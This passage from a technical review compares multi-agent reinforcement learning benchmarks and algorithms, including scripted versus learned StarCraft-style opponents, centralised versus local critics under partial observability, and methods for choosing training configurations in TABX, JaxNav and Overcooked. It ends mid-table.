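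Deng and colleagues suggest that harder maps produce tactics that transfer better, because three Stalkers can beat three Zealots by brute force but need to kite four or five. QPLEX's results fit this well, with win rates of 36, 51 and 86 per cent against three, four and five Zealots. MAPPO's win rate also rises, from 41 to 54 per cent. But QMIX does best against four Zealots, and HAPPO's win rate falls from 37 per cent to zero, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

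Deng and colleagues changed the maps and rewrote part of SMAC's code to let two players fight, but their study lacks a useful control. Testing the SMAC-trained teams against the default script in the new code would confirm that they lose because of the opponents' scripts rather than the changes to the game. Other researchers have started to use the benchmark anyway. For example, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested a new policy-gradient method, in *MARPO*, on it as well as on SMAC and SMACv2.

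### TABX's heuristic opponent, step by step

SMAC-Hard changes the enemy by swapping whole scripts, while TABX has one script with adjustable numbers. At every time step, each scripted unit first chooses a target. Assassins and Healers follow the role rules described earlier, and any other unit picks the nearest visible enemy. The unit then takes the first of these actions that applies:

1. Attack (or heal), if a valid target is within reach and the wait since the last attack is over.
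2. Turn towards the chosen target, if turning would bring it within reach.
3. Retreat, if the unit is a Ranger and an enemy is closer than a fraction ξ of the unit's attack range.
4. Move into position, which is behind the target for an Assassin, near the patient for a Healer and in front of the target for other units.
5. Go to where the target was last seen, if it is now out of sight.
6. Search by turning on the spot. A Ranger goes to a nearby bush first.

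Finally, with probability ε, the unit acts at random instead. Attacking comes before retreating, so an Archer that is ready to shoot does so even at close range and backs away between shots.

*TABX* defines five difficulty tiers. The last column applies ξ to an Archer, whose attack range is 27.

| Tier | Chance of a random action, ε | Retreat threshold, ξ | Archer retreats from enemies closer than |
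|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Novice | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| Advanced | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Expert | 0.01 | 0.7 | 18.9 |

Each harder tier has a lower ε and a higher ξ. Suppose MAPPO beats QMIX by 5 points against novice opponents and by 20 against medium ones. MAPPO might cope better with enemies that make fewer mistakes, or with archers that keep their distance, but comparing results across tiers would not show which. Testing ε = 0.5 with ξ = 0.3 and ε = 0.2 with ξ = 0.1 would separate the two explanations. TABX lets researchers set ε and ξ independently, so these tests require no new code.

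The problem does not arise when the enemy has no Rangers. In the ambush scenario, the only enemy is TheKing, a melee unit, so ξ has no effect and a sweep over tiers changes only the share of random actions.

*TABX* also tested trained teams against every tier from random to expert, averaging over four scenarios and three seeds. Win rates were higher overall than in tests with unfamiliar units or terrain, and the paper concludes that changes in units and terrain matter more for robustness. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the tiers include an enemy that acts entirely at random, and there is no common scale for comparing a change of tier with, say, a change in health. All the teams used MAPPO, so the test does not compare learning algorithms.

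### Learning algorithms on both sides

In *StarCraft+*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the StarCraft II Battle Arena (SC2BA), which lets learning algorithms control both armies. They tested eight algorithms, including IQL, VDN, QMIX, COMA and DOP (a policy-gradient method with a decomposed critic), but not IPPO or MAPPO.

In the paired mode, two teams train against each other for ten million steps. An algorithm's score is its average win rate against all eight algorithms, including itself, on seven maps with equal armies. For most of training, DOP had the best score on four maps and QMIX on two. QMIX, VDN and QPLEX gradually caught up, and their final overall averages were close to DOP's.

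Unlike SMAC's win rates, these scores measure the algorithms only against each other. Every win for one algorithm is a loss for another, so the average over all pairings cannot exceed 50 per cent. If all eight algorithms improved equally, none of their scores would change. A rising win rate against a fixed script, as in SMAC, at least shows that the team has become better at beating that script.

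The ranking also depends on the armies being equal. COMA was the weakest algorithm on the equal maps, but on 5m_vs_6m, Li and colleagues gave it six Marines and each opponent five. Every opponent, including DOP, lost almost every battle, so the extra Marine mattered more than the difference between the best algorithm and the worst.

In the mixed mode, one team learns against opponents that do not change during training, so this is again an ordinary cooperative task. The opponent in each battle is either one of eight trained teams or the game's built-in AI, chosen at random. Results were steadier than in the paired mode, and DOP reached an average win rate of about 80 per cent.

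Li and colleagues trained all eight algorithms in three ways (paired, mixed and against the built-in AI alone) and played the first two groups against the third. Both the paired and mixed teams won more often than those trained only against the built-in AI. Paired training did slightly better than mixed training, but the paired experiments ran for ten million steps and the mixed ones for two million, so the extra practice may explain the difference. The mixed teams had also practised against trained versions of the same eight algorithms, so this is a weaker test of how teams handle unfamiliar opponents than SMAC-Hard's.

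### Why the two kinds of ranking can differ

*TABX* compares algorithms on the same scenarios both against a scripted opponent and against each other. Against the medium script, IPPO wins more often than MAPPO in crossfire, vsrangers and ambush. In matches between policies that had each trained only against that script, with separate policies for the two sides, MAPPO had the strongest average performance over all eight scenarios.

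The two results need not conflict, since MAPPO could lead on average and still lose to IPPO in those three scenarios. But a real reversal is possible, because a team's win rate against a script does not limit its win rate against another team. Suppose team A has learned to hide until SMAC's enemies get stuck, and wins 98 per cent of its battles, while team B fights in the open and wins 90 per cent. If the two teams meet, B does not get stuck, so A's trick fails and B may win most of the battles.

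Matches between learners have a similar weakness, because the ranking depends on who takes part. Suppose A beats B in 70 per cent of battles, B beats C in 70 per cent, and C beats A in 70 per cent. All three average 50 per cent. Now add D, which plays exactly like C. B's average rises to 57 per cent and A's falls to 43, although neither has changed. The choice of opponents affects this ranking just as the choice of maps affects an average win rate on SMAC.

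Beating a single learned opponent can be as misleading as beating a single script. Hawili and colleagues cite a football-simulator experiment in which an agent learned to beat a frozen copy of an earlier agent but then played poorly against the built-in bot.

### Scripts and ratings in MARL-BattleGrounds

MARL-BattleGrounds combines scripted opponents with a tournament. Its three scripts, TDM-Alpha, TDM-Beta and TDM-Gamma, receive only information that a learned agent could have. In the first tournament, these scripts and six trained teams played 200 games per pairing on five maps not used in training, swapping ends between paired games.

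The results are converted to Elo ratings, a measure borrowed from chess. A side rated d points above its opponent has a 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of winning a game that is not drawn. Recurrent IPPO came first with 1,441, and the average rating is 1,200, so it should win about 80 per cent of the games that are not drawn against an average entrant. All six trained teams finished above all three scripts.

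After 40 million training steps, all six teams were losing to the scripts, by between 1.7 points per game (QMIX) and 12.5 (IPPO without memory). They first won half their games against the scripts after 51 to 166 million steps, depending on the team. By 250 million steps, recurrent IPPO won 579 of 600 games. A study that stopped at 40 million steps would have ranked QMIX first against the scripts, but QMIX did not finish in the top two.

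Recurrent IPPO's 579 wins show more than a fit to familiar scripts. During training, 60 per cent of a team's games were against its current self, 35 per cent against earlier copies or other trained teams, and only 5 per cent against TDM-Alpha or TDM-Beta. No team trained against TDM-Gamma, yet recurrent IPPO must have won at least 179 of its 200 games against that script, because it played only 400 games against the other two. TDM-Gamma was not completely new, since Hawili and colleagues used games against it to choose which saved version of each team to enter. The contrast with SMAC-Hard's zeros suggests that varied practice helps, though the games and scripts are too different for a direct comparison.

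A team that beats a script from an even start may still lose to it from a difficult position. MARL-BattleGrounds includes eight nearly lost positions against TDM-Alpha or TDM-Beta, each with a known way to win. Recurrent IPPO won 7 of 2,048 games from these positions, and no entrant did significantly better than random play in any of the eight positions.

A rating also measures strength only relative to the other entrants. The game's lead developer, who controlled all five agents and had unlimited thinking time, beat recurrent IPPO in all three of their games (21–4, 20–8 and 21–1).

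For cooperative comparisons, the most useful part of MARL-BattleGrounds is its planned release of teams from many stages of training. A frozen team can serve as a fixed opponent, just as a script can, so researchers could compare IPPO and MAPPO against opponents of several strengths while keeping the map and units the same. The ratings are less useful for these comparisons because they depend partly on how well an algorithm learns while its opponents are changing, which a benchmark with a fixed enemy does not test. Each algorithm also entered only one trained team. The published uncertainty covers replaying games with that team but not training it again from a new seed, so the ratings are better evidence about the six teams than about the algorithms that trained them.

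## Varying what agents can see to compare centralised and independent critics

On SMAC and SMACv2, MAPPO mostly doesn't win more often than IPPO, even though its critic sees the full state during training and IPPO's sees only one agent's observation. One would expect the extra information to help most when each agent sees little of the battle.

### Near-ties on SMAC and SMACv2

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues raised the question in 2020, when IPPO beat another group's published MAPPO scores on three of SMAC's hardest maps. A year later, Yu and colleagues trained both algorithms themselves and found almost no difference. These are the median win rates in per cent from the two studies:

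| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9.0 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| 3m | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The borrowed scores don't fully explain the 2020 result. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also replaced the local critics in their own code with critics given the full state, and the agents did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps. They concluded that the value of the full state in SMAC was unclear.

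The exact input to the critic may be part of the answer. The 2021 column for MAPPO uses a critic without duplicate features. In tests by Yu and colleagues on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, keeping the duplicates lowered MAPPO's result by about 21 points, so removing them made more difference there than choosing a centralised critic over a local one. However, results on that map vary widely between seeds, so this is weak evidence.

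On 22 of the 23 SMAC maps, the win rates of IPPO and the tidied version of MAPPO were within four percentage points of each other. The exception was 27m_vs_30m, the map with the most agents, where MAPPO won 93.8 per cent of battles and IPPO won 69.5 per cent. Both won at least 96.9 per cent on 17 maps, so those maps could hardly have shown a difference.

SMACv2 leaves more room for a difference between IPPO and MAPPO. Ellis and colleagues trained several algorithms for ten million steps with three seeds. Win rates were roughly even on maps with equal armies and very low where the enemy had extra units, particularly with 20 agents against 23. IPPO and MAPPO performed nearly identically, and Ellis and colleagues took this as a sign that MAPPO gained little from the full state. IPPO mostly used settings chosen for MAPPO, which should have favoured MAPPO if it favoured either.

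QMIX was generally the strongest algorithm in that experiment. It clearly beat MAPPO on two Protoss maps, protoss_20_vs_20 and protoss_10_vs_11. On most of the others, the two performed similarly by the end, but QMIX needed fewer steps to get there. MAPPO was still improving on several of the larger maps when training stopped.

MAPPO does have an advantage in some other games. In Hanabi, Yu and colleagues found that its lead grew with the number of players:

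| Players | MAPPO | IPPO | MAPPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 2.29 |

These are average scores out of a possible 25. The rules stay the same, but adding players changes both the number of learning agents and who can see which cards. Either change could explain the trend.

### Why a better-informed critic may not help

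A critic is used only in training, so it can help only by improving the updates to the agents' policies. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lyu, Xiao and colleagues proved that a critic given one agent's history and a critic given all the agents' histories produce the same policy update on average, once they have learned accurate values.

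The reason is that an accurate local critic has already averaged over everything the agent can't know:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(**h**, **a**)],

where hᵢ and aᵢ are agent i's history and action, **h** and **a** are those of the whole team, and the average runs over the teammates' histories and actions.

Their example is the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions. Suppose the first agent picks action 1. The team earns 11 if the second agent also picks action 1, −30 if it picks action 2, and 0 if it picks action 3. If the second agent chooses at random, a local critic learns that action 1 is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3.

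A centralised critic learns all three payoffs exactly, including the 11. But the first agent doesn't control its teammate, so its updates use 11, −30 and 0 equally often, and these also average −6.3. With either critic, the agents therefore become less likely to choose the action that could earn the most. The centralised critic also makes the updates noisier, because its values for action 1 have a standard deviation of about 17, while the local critic always gives −6.3.

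The proof assumes accurate critics and covers simpler methods than PPO. It also covers critics that see the agents' histories, whereas many centralised critics see only the current state. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a state-only critic can be systematically wrong, because the state doesn't record what the agents have found out.

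In one of their examples, two agents face two doors, and a tiger is behind one of them. Each time the agents listen, the team loses 2 points and each agent gets a hint that is right 85 per cent of the time. The agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. If all four hints place the tiger behind the same door, opening the other door earns about 20 points on average. A critic that sees only the tiger's position gives listening the same value, about −18, whatever the agents have heard, so it can't distinguish agents with good evidence of where the tiger is from agents with none.

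A critic that sees both the state and the agents' histories avoids this bias, though its updates can be even noisier. Lyu and colleagues recommend this kind of critic and count Yu and colleagues' MAPPO as an example.

In practice, no critic is fully accurate, and a value based on one agent's history is usually harder to learn than one based on the state. The choice is therefore a trade-off, because a centralised critic may have smaller errors but produce noisier policy updates. Lyu and colleagues don't expect either kind to perform better in every task. In one of their tasks, Capture Target, agents on a grid have to catch a moving target at the same moment. When they enlarged the grid from 6×6 to 12×12, the agents with a centralised critic fell notably further behind those with local critics.

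SMAC is poorly suited to comparing centralised and independent critics. Lyu and colleagues found that in some SMAC tasks, information about distant units rarely affects what an agent should do. In those tasks, an agent's own observation contains most of the information a critic needs, and a critic given only the state introduces little bias. If this is why IPPO and MAPPO perform similarly on SMAC, their performance should differ on tasks where agents can't see important information.

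### TABX scenarios that need more or less hidden information

*TABX* tests this idea with scenarios that its designers built to differ in how useful the full state is to a critic. The table describes five of its eight main scenarios:

| Scenario | Situation | Expected value of the full state |
|---|---|---|
| crossfire | agents use lava to gain a better position, and each can see most of the enemy | minimal |
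| vsrangers | short-range agents have to close in on long-range enemies | weak |
| ambush | two Cannons use bushes to fight a strengthened TheKing | limited |
| clover | agents start back to back, with enemies hidden or out of view | high |
| ribbon | as in clover, but enemies can also approach from blind spots | high |

The other three scenarios test choosing targets, using terrain and coordinating attacks. All the algorithms trained against the medium script with five seeds.

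The three scenarios where IPPO beat MAPPO against that script (crossfire, vsrangers and ambush) are the ones where the designers expected the full state to add little. If the extra information were merely useless, the algorithms should tie, so IPPO's lead suggests that the centralised critic hurt performance. Possible causes are noisier updates and a larger input full of irrelevant details. *TABX* suggests that centralised critics sometimes generalise poorly or give misleading values.

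MAPPO's critic estimated values much more accurately than IPPO's in clover and ribbon, but had little or no advantage in accuracy in the local scenarios.

Win rates differed most clearly in an experiment on ribbon where both algorithms trained for a billion steps, at least ten times as long as in the main experiments. MAPPO eventually won nearly every battle, while IPPO continued to perform poorly. Slow learning therefore probably does not explain IPPO's failure.

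*TABX* says that IPPO struggled because ribbon was designed to require global coordination, but the designers' intention can't establish this. Once trained, MAPPO's agents won almost every battle with the same fan-shaped views as IPPO's and no access to the full state. Agents can therefore win ribbon with local observations alone, though using the full state in training may have helped MAPPO's agents learn how.

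A centralised critic can also change training outcomes for reasons unrelated to hidden enemies. In Move Box, another task Lyu and colleagues tested, two agents can push a heavy box to a nearby target for 10 points or a distant one for 100. Agents whose critics used histories, whether local or centralised, learned to push the box to the nearby target, while those whose critic received only the state learned to reach the distant one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the critic's bias may, by chance, have moved the agents away from a poor strategy. Something similar could have happened in ribbon.

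### What the value errors show

The measurements of accuracy in *TABX* need a closer look, because they link what the critic sees to how well the agents play. For each trained team, the procedure was:

1. Record 128 stretches of play, each 512 steps long, with the current policy.
2. Pick one state at random from each stretch.
3. Play on from each of those states 128 times, and average the returns to get a reference value, V*.
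4. Average |V − V*| over the 128 states, where V is the critic's estimate.

This takes 16,384 continuations per team, which is practical only in a fast simulator. The differences in error between the two critics look small, but many of the values are small too. With a discount factor of 0.99, a win 200 steps away adds only about 0.13 to the value of the current state.

The test favours MAPPO by construction. Suppose an agent can't tell whether the enemies behind it are near or far, and both are equally likely. The true value is 0.2 if they are near and 0.8 if they are far. The best local estimate is 0.5, so IPPO's critic has an error of 0.3 in either case, while MAPPO's critic, which sees the full state, can have no error. Yet according to the 2021 proof, an accurate local critic and an accurate centralised critic can give the same policy update on average. A lower error for MAPPO in clover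 and ribbon therefore partly results from measuring values from the full state, and doesn't necessarily make its agents any better.

*TABX* tries to connect the errors to performance by correlating the difference in value error between IPPO and MAPPO with the difference in their episode returns across the eight scenarios. The correlation is −0.82 (p = 0.013), so IPPO's returns tended to be lower, relative to MAPPO's, in scenarios where its critic was relatively less accurate. *TABX* concludes that even modest reductions in error lead to meaningful gains in performance.

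With only eight scenarios, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this correlation is wide. By a standard calculation it runs from about −0.97 to −0.27, so the relationship could be very strong or fairly weak. Using individual seeds instead of averages gives a correlation of −0.68, with a much smaller p-value. But the seeds for one scenario share its units, terrain and enemy, so they provide little evidence about whether the pattern would hold in new scenarios.

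The correlation also doesn't show whether low critic error leads to good play or results from it. Each critic is judged on its own team's policy, and different policies reach different states. Outcomes are easier to predict for a team that wins nearly every battle than for one that wins half, so good play could cause low errors. A fairer test would train both kinds of critic on the same fixed policy and compare them on the same states. It could also compare the local critic's estimates with the average V* over situations that look the same to the agent, which is the value the local critic is supposed to learn.

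### An experiment that changes only sight

The scenarios in *TABX* are contrasting cases, and they don't vary what agents can see step by step while holding everything else fixed. Crossfire and ribbon differ in units, terrain and starting positions as well as in what the agents can see, and any of these differences could explain why IPPO leads in one and MAPPO in the other. *TABX* calls its experiments "primarily illustrative".

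TABX also differs from SMAC in ways unrelated to sight, so its results don't directly explain the ties in SMAC. One experiment copied three SMAX maps into TABX and matched the units as closely as possible. TABX was harder on 2s3z and 6h_vs_8z, where agents had to learn to turn and aim. On 5m_vs_6m, agents in TABX started more slowly but overtook those in SMAX after about two million steps.

To isolate the effect of sight range, a researcher would keep one scenario and change only what the agents observe. In *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Wu and Wu (2025) represent sight range as a single number, d, in foraging, warehouse and SMAC tasks. On a ten-by-ten foraging grid, an agent with d = 2 sees a five-by-five patch around itself, and an agent with d = 10 sees the whole grid.

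Their own method serves a different purpose. It changes d between training episodes to find the range at which agents learn best. For each range, it calculates

average recent return + 2√(log min(e, 5000) / N),

where e is the number of the current episode and N is how many of the last 5,000 episodes used that range. It then picks the range with the highest total, so it favours ranges that have worked well but still tries neglected ones. The widest range isn't always best, because seeing more also gives agents more irrelevant information to learn to ignore.

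To compare critics, the researcher would instead fix d for a whole training run. IPPO and MAPPO could train at d = 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 with the same grid, players and food. At d = 10, IPPO's critic already sees the whole grid, so MAPPO should have almost no advantage. Any remaining gap would probably come from the format of the critic's input or from other differences in the code. If MAPPO's lead grew as d fell, limited sight would be the cause, but a lead of the same size at every range would need another explanation.

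Reducing d limits IPPO's critic, but it also limits the policies of both algorithms, which makes the task harder. A second experiment could separate these effects by holding the policies at d = 2 and widening only the critic's view:

| Policy sees | Critic sees |
|---|---|
| 5×5 patch | the same 5×5 patch |
| 5×5 patch | a 9×9 patch around the same agent |
| 5×5 patch | the patches of all the agents combined |
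| 5×5 patch | the whole grid |

The trained agents would have the same information in all four versions, so any difference in their scores would come from training. The third row would also show whether the critic benefits from information that a teammate has, or only from information that no agent has.

The same experiment would take more care in TABX, where narrowing a unit's field of view can also narrow its attack. A researcher could edit the code to change which units' entries TABX sets to zero in an agent's observation, without changing the rules for attacks. A simpler option is to start clover's agents facing the same way instead of back to back. This changes how much their first views overlap without changing the units or terrain, but it also leaves them less ready to fight enemies behind them.

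### Changing one probability in SMACv2

SMACv2 comes closer to a controlled test. Ellis and colleagues first compared SMAC's fixed sight and attack ranges with the true StarCraft II values. MAPPO performed slightly worse with the true values on five-unit maps. However, the comparison changed both ranges together and tested only MAPPO.

The extended partial observability challenge changes only which agents can see each enemy. The first agent to see an enemy can always see it when it is in range, and each teammate can see it too with probability p. If several agents first see the enemy at the same moment, the game picks one of them at random to count as the first. If that agent dies, the next agent to come within sight range of the enemy takes its place, and the game redraws whether each of the others can see the enemy.

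Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO at p = 0, 0.5 and 1 on three maps, one for each race, with three seeds. Six agents fought five enemies.

Hiding enemies from teammates greatly reduced win rates. The teams came close to solving the task in several cases at p = 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0. Hidden information can therefore matter a lot in StarCraft battles, even though it seems to matter little on most SMAC maps.

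Win rates at p = 0.5 were similar to those at p = 0, even though an average of 3.5 of the six agents can see a given enemy at p = 0.5, compared with one at p = 0 and six at p = 1. Ellis and colleagues point out that agents still find it hard to agree on a target when some of them can't see it. At p = 0.5, the chance that all six can see a given enemy is only 1 in 32.

The size of the effect also depended on two other settings. In an earlier version of the test, agents still received SMAC's list of permitted actions, from which they could tell when an enemy was in range, and the value of p made little difference. Ellis and colleagues removed the list from the final version, where attacking an out-of-range enemy does nothing.

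They also made the battle easier by using six agents instead of five. With five agents against five enemies and no list, the gap between p = 0 and p = 1 was smaller than with six. Their explanation is that agents in the harder battle had too many basic problems to solve for the choice of target to matter much. A researcher who had tested only the original version could have concluded that hiding enemies from teammates has little effect in StarCraft.

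QMIX generally lost less performance than MAPPO when p fell from 1 to 0. Ellis and colleagues suggest that QMIX may be better at using the full state to make up for what its agents can't see. This is possible, but both algorithms use the full state in training, and they differ in almost everything else about how they learn. The comparison therefore can't show what a centralised critic contributes.

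The experiment did not include IPPO. Running it at the same three probabilities would take 27 training runs, and the equivalent set for MAPPO took 36 to 48 hours on eight graphics processors. If, with the same code and settings, MAPPO outperformed IPPO at p = 0 but tied with it at p = 1, this would be direct evidence that a centralised critic helps when teammates see different things. If they tied at every value of p, hidden enemies would be a less likely explanation for MAPPO's success in ribbon.

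## Training and testing on different configurations

In the experiments on sight, each team fought its test battles under the conditions it had trained in. A team that wins when every agent can see the enemy might lose when only one can, and an algorithm that learns well under either condition alone might struggle to learn both at once. A configurable environment can test each of these possibilities, but the best algorithm can differ from one comparison to another.

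### Three ways to compare two algorithms

Let J(A, p → θ) be the expected win rate on configuration θ of a team that algorithm A trained on configurations drawn from a distribution p. The J(A, θ) used so far is then J(A, θ → θ), because training and testing used the same configuration. The advantage of A over B can mean any of these:

| Comparison | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | J(A, θ → θ) − J(B, θ → θ), for each θ | Which algorithm learns best when it trains afresh on each configuration? |
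| Mixed training | E[J(A, p → θ) − J(B, p → θ)], with θ drawn from p | Which learns best when one team has to handle a mixture? |
| Held-out testing | E[J(A, p → θ) − J(B, p → θ)], with θ drawn from q | Whose teams still win on configurations they never met? |

Here q is a distribution of test configurations that p never produces. These invented win rates show how the answers can differ:

| Training | Test | A | B |
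|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground only | Open ground | 90 | 80 |
| Swamp only | Swamp | 80 | 75 |
| Open ground and swamp | Both, averaged | 65 | 72 |
| Open ground and swamp | Lava | 50 | 35 |

Algorithm A learns each kind of ground better than B does, but B performs better on the mixture. B might have done so by learning one routine for open ground and another for swamps, neither of which works on lava.

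SMAC uses separate training. SMACv2 uses mixed training because each unit type has the same probability in training and testing, although Ellis and colleagues describe its test battles as "previously unseen settings". Five units drawn from three types can form only 21 line-ups. A team will probably meet nearly all of them over ten million training steps, so little in the test battles is new except the exact starting positions. MARL-BattleGrounds uses held-out testing, since no team trained on the five maps in its tournament.

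As with SMAC-Hard's scripts, a low held-out win rate may only mean that the new configuration is harder. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) addresses this problem in a benchmark for single agents that balance several rewards. The paper divides the score of a generalist, trained on many configurations, by the best known score for the test configuration, which can come from specialists trained only on that configuration. Suppose a team wins 45 per cent of its battles with units it has never used. If specialists win 50 per cent with those units, the team has achieved 90 per cent of their win rate, but if they win 95 per cent, it has achieved less than half.

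Scores on the training configurations also help explain poor results on unseen ones. Teoh and colleagues left one stage of a Super Mario game out of training, and their agents scored almost nothing on it. They suggest that the agents had memorised the other stages. But the best algorithm reached only 7% of the achievable score across the game's stages, so the agents may have had little skill to transfer.

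### How training methods choose configurations

Mixed training needs a rule for choosing the next configuration. The simplest is domain randomisation, which draws every setting at random from a fixed range. Many of the resulting battles may be trivial or impossible, so most methods of unsupervised environment design (UED) choose configurations based on how well the agents are performing.

Many of them look for high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a configuration and the return that the current policy π gets there:

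regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ).

U is the expected return and π* is the best policy for θ. Choosing configurations by low return alone would favour unwinnable battles. Their regret is zero because even the best policy loses them.

Computing regret requires the best policy for every configuration, and researchers who already had those policies would not need to train. UED methods therefore estimate it. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examine the two most common estimates:

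MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0)

T is the episode length, R_max is the highest return the agents have achieved on that configuration, V is the critic's estimate, and Aₜ is the advantage at step t. Both estimates are high when the agents do better than the critic predicts.

Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random configurations, which the UED literature calls levels, and scores each with one of these estimates. It stores the high scorers and reuses them during training, favouring those with the highest scores and those it has not used recently. In a stricter version, robust PLR, the policy learns only from stored configurations. ACCEL works like PLR but also makes small random changes to high-scoring configurations, such as adding a wall, to produce new ones near the limit of what the agents can do.

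Sampling for learnability (SFL), which Rutherford and colleagues introduced, chooses training configurations by success rate instead of regret. It runs the current policy on thousands of random configurations, measures the success rate w on each, and trains on those with the highest w(1 − w). This score is 0.25 when the agents succeed half the time, 0.09 when they succeed 90 per cent of the time, and zero when they always succeed or always fail.

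### What the regret estimates select in JaxNav

In JaxNav, wheeled robots cross an 11-by-11-metre area with randomly placed walls. Each robot senses obstacles within six metres and receives the direction of its goal. Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 single-robot layouts with success rates (w) spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC did not correlate with w(1 − w) and correlated slightly with w. PVL correlated weakly with w(1 − w) but also gave high scores to many solved layouts.

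The stored layouts were therefore too easy. With MaxMC, the median success rate was 98 per cent on the layouts that PLR stored and 100 per cent on those that ACCEL stored, compared with 61 per cent for SFL. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause. A robot that sees only nearby walls can't judge well how the run will end, so the critic's predictions may be too low even on layouts that the robot always solves.

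Another experiment supports this diagnosis. It scored layouts by the true failure rate and left out unsolvable ones, which comes close to using the real regret, and training worked about as well as with SFL. So training on high-regret layouts seems sound, and the weakness seems to be in the regret estimates.

In JaxNav, with four robots trained by IPPO, neither PLR nor ACCEL beat plain randomisation, while SFL beat all three. SFL led both on 100 random layouts with four robots, which test mixed training, and on a hand-designed set with one to ten robots, which is closer to held-out testing. Every method received the same number of policy updates, but computing time differed. On one type of graphics card, an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run about 18. JaxNav's robots share only part of their reward and mostly have to keep out of each other's way, so the task requires less cooperation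 than a StarCraft battle.

An average over configurations can hide a difference in reliability. In the single-robot version, Rutherford and colleagues tested each method on 10,000 random solvable layouts. The average success rates were similar, but SFL succeeded more often on its worst layouts than the other methods did on theirs. They identified each method's worst layouts from ten attempts per layout, then measured success on new attempts, because some layouts would have been in the worst group only through bad luck.

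### New terrain and new units in TABX

The *TABX* study always used MAPPO as the learner, combined with domain randomisation, PLR, robust PLR, ACCEL and SFL. The study had four training set-ups, each with its own two armies and six terrain zones. Training varied either the units (maximum health, speed and attack damage) or the zones (type, position, size and strength) for 50 million steps against novice opponents. For each set-up, the trained teams fought three test battles with different terrain or four with different units.

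Most methods improved a great deal on the terrain tests. On the unit tests, every method finished with an average win rate below 50 per cent, and the replay methods did significantly worse than plain randomisation. When training varied only one attribute, teams trained with varied health won far fewer battles than those trained with varied speed or damage.

*TABX* concludes that new unit attributes are a different kind of challenge from new terrain, but its terrain tests are closer to the training conditions than its attribute tests. The terrain tests use the same armies and the same number of lava, bush and swamp zones as training. Only the layout changes, and it also varied during training. *TABX* does not list the ranges used in training. If the test layouts fall within those ranges, the terrain tests measure the results of mixed training.

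The unit tests replace members of the learning team with other types of unit. In one set-up, the agents trained as two Farmers, a Mammoth and two Archers. One test kept that line-up, and the others used these teams:

- two TheKings, a Mammoth and two Deadeyes
- a Mammoth and four Archers
- an Assassin, three TheKings and a Cannon

A new unit type brings a new attack range, body size and wait between attacks, and training had varied none of these. The Cannon is the clearest case. None of the four learning teams had one in training, but 8 of the 12 changed teams do. Its attack range is 40, while the longest on any training team was the Archer's 27. Agents can observe their own attack range, so a policy could adjust to it, but no agent had trained with a range that long.

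The new teams also differ in strength. The team with the Cannon has 1,208 total health points, compared with 885 for the team used in training. The study did not train specialists on the 12 changed teams, so it is unclear how winnable those battles are.

### Is health the problem, or difficulty?

One of the two reasons *TABX* gives for the poor results on units is that the space of unit settings has many more dimensions than that of terrain settings, because every agent has several attributes. A simple count does not support this. With three attributes per agent, the teams of five to nine agents have 15 to 27 settings, while six terrain zones, each with a type, two coordinates, two axis lengths and a strength, have 36.

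The other reason is that unit settings, and health in particular, cover a wider range of difficulty. This is more convincing because the experiments that varied only health, only speed or only damage all changed one number per agent, so the number of settings can't explain why varying health gave worse results. An Archer with 20 health dies from one hit by an Assassin, while an Archer with 80 survives three. If training includes many battles that the agents nearly always lose or nearly always win, they learn little from those battles.

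However, if health is hard to generalise over because it changes difficulty the most, the experiment has not shown that health is inherently harder than speed. The range chosen for speed may have changed the battles less. A fairer comparison would set each attribute's range so that a fixed reference team's win rate changes by the same amount, for example from 30 to 70 per cent. Even then, changing health would also change the reward for each hit.

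*TABX* suggests that the replay methods fell behind because agents need experience with varied unit attributes, and because a wide range of difficulty disrupts methods that keep adjusting which configurations they choose. The JaxNav results suggest a simpler possibility, that the replay methods kept returning to battles the agents had already mastered. Win rates on the stored configurations would show whether this happened in TABX.

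Rutherford and colleagues designed SFL for tasks without randomness, where a success rate of 50 per cent means that the agents still have something to learn. But TABX's novice opponents act at random half the time, so SFL can give its highest score to a battle from which the agents have nothing left to learn. This happens if even the best team would win only half the time because of the enemy's lucky moves.

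### Unfamiliar kitchens

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues ran a stricter held-out test in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024). They trained pairs of cooks with MAPPO on generated kitchens for about 400 million steps, with five seeds, then tested them on Overcooked's five standard kitchens. Each delivered soup earns 20 points.

One of their methods, PAIRED, trains a second network to build the kitchens by placing the walls, pots and ingredients. This network's reward is an estimate of regret based on the difference between the returns of two sets of agents. They also tried several designs for the cooks' network. The table gives average returns in the standard kitchens for an ordinary recurrent network and for a "mixture of experts", which replaces one layer with several small networks and blends their outputs.

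| Training kitchens | Ordinary network | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 2.84 | 4.21 |
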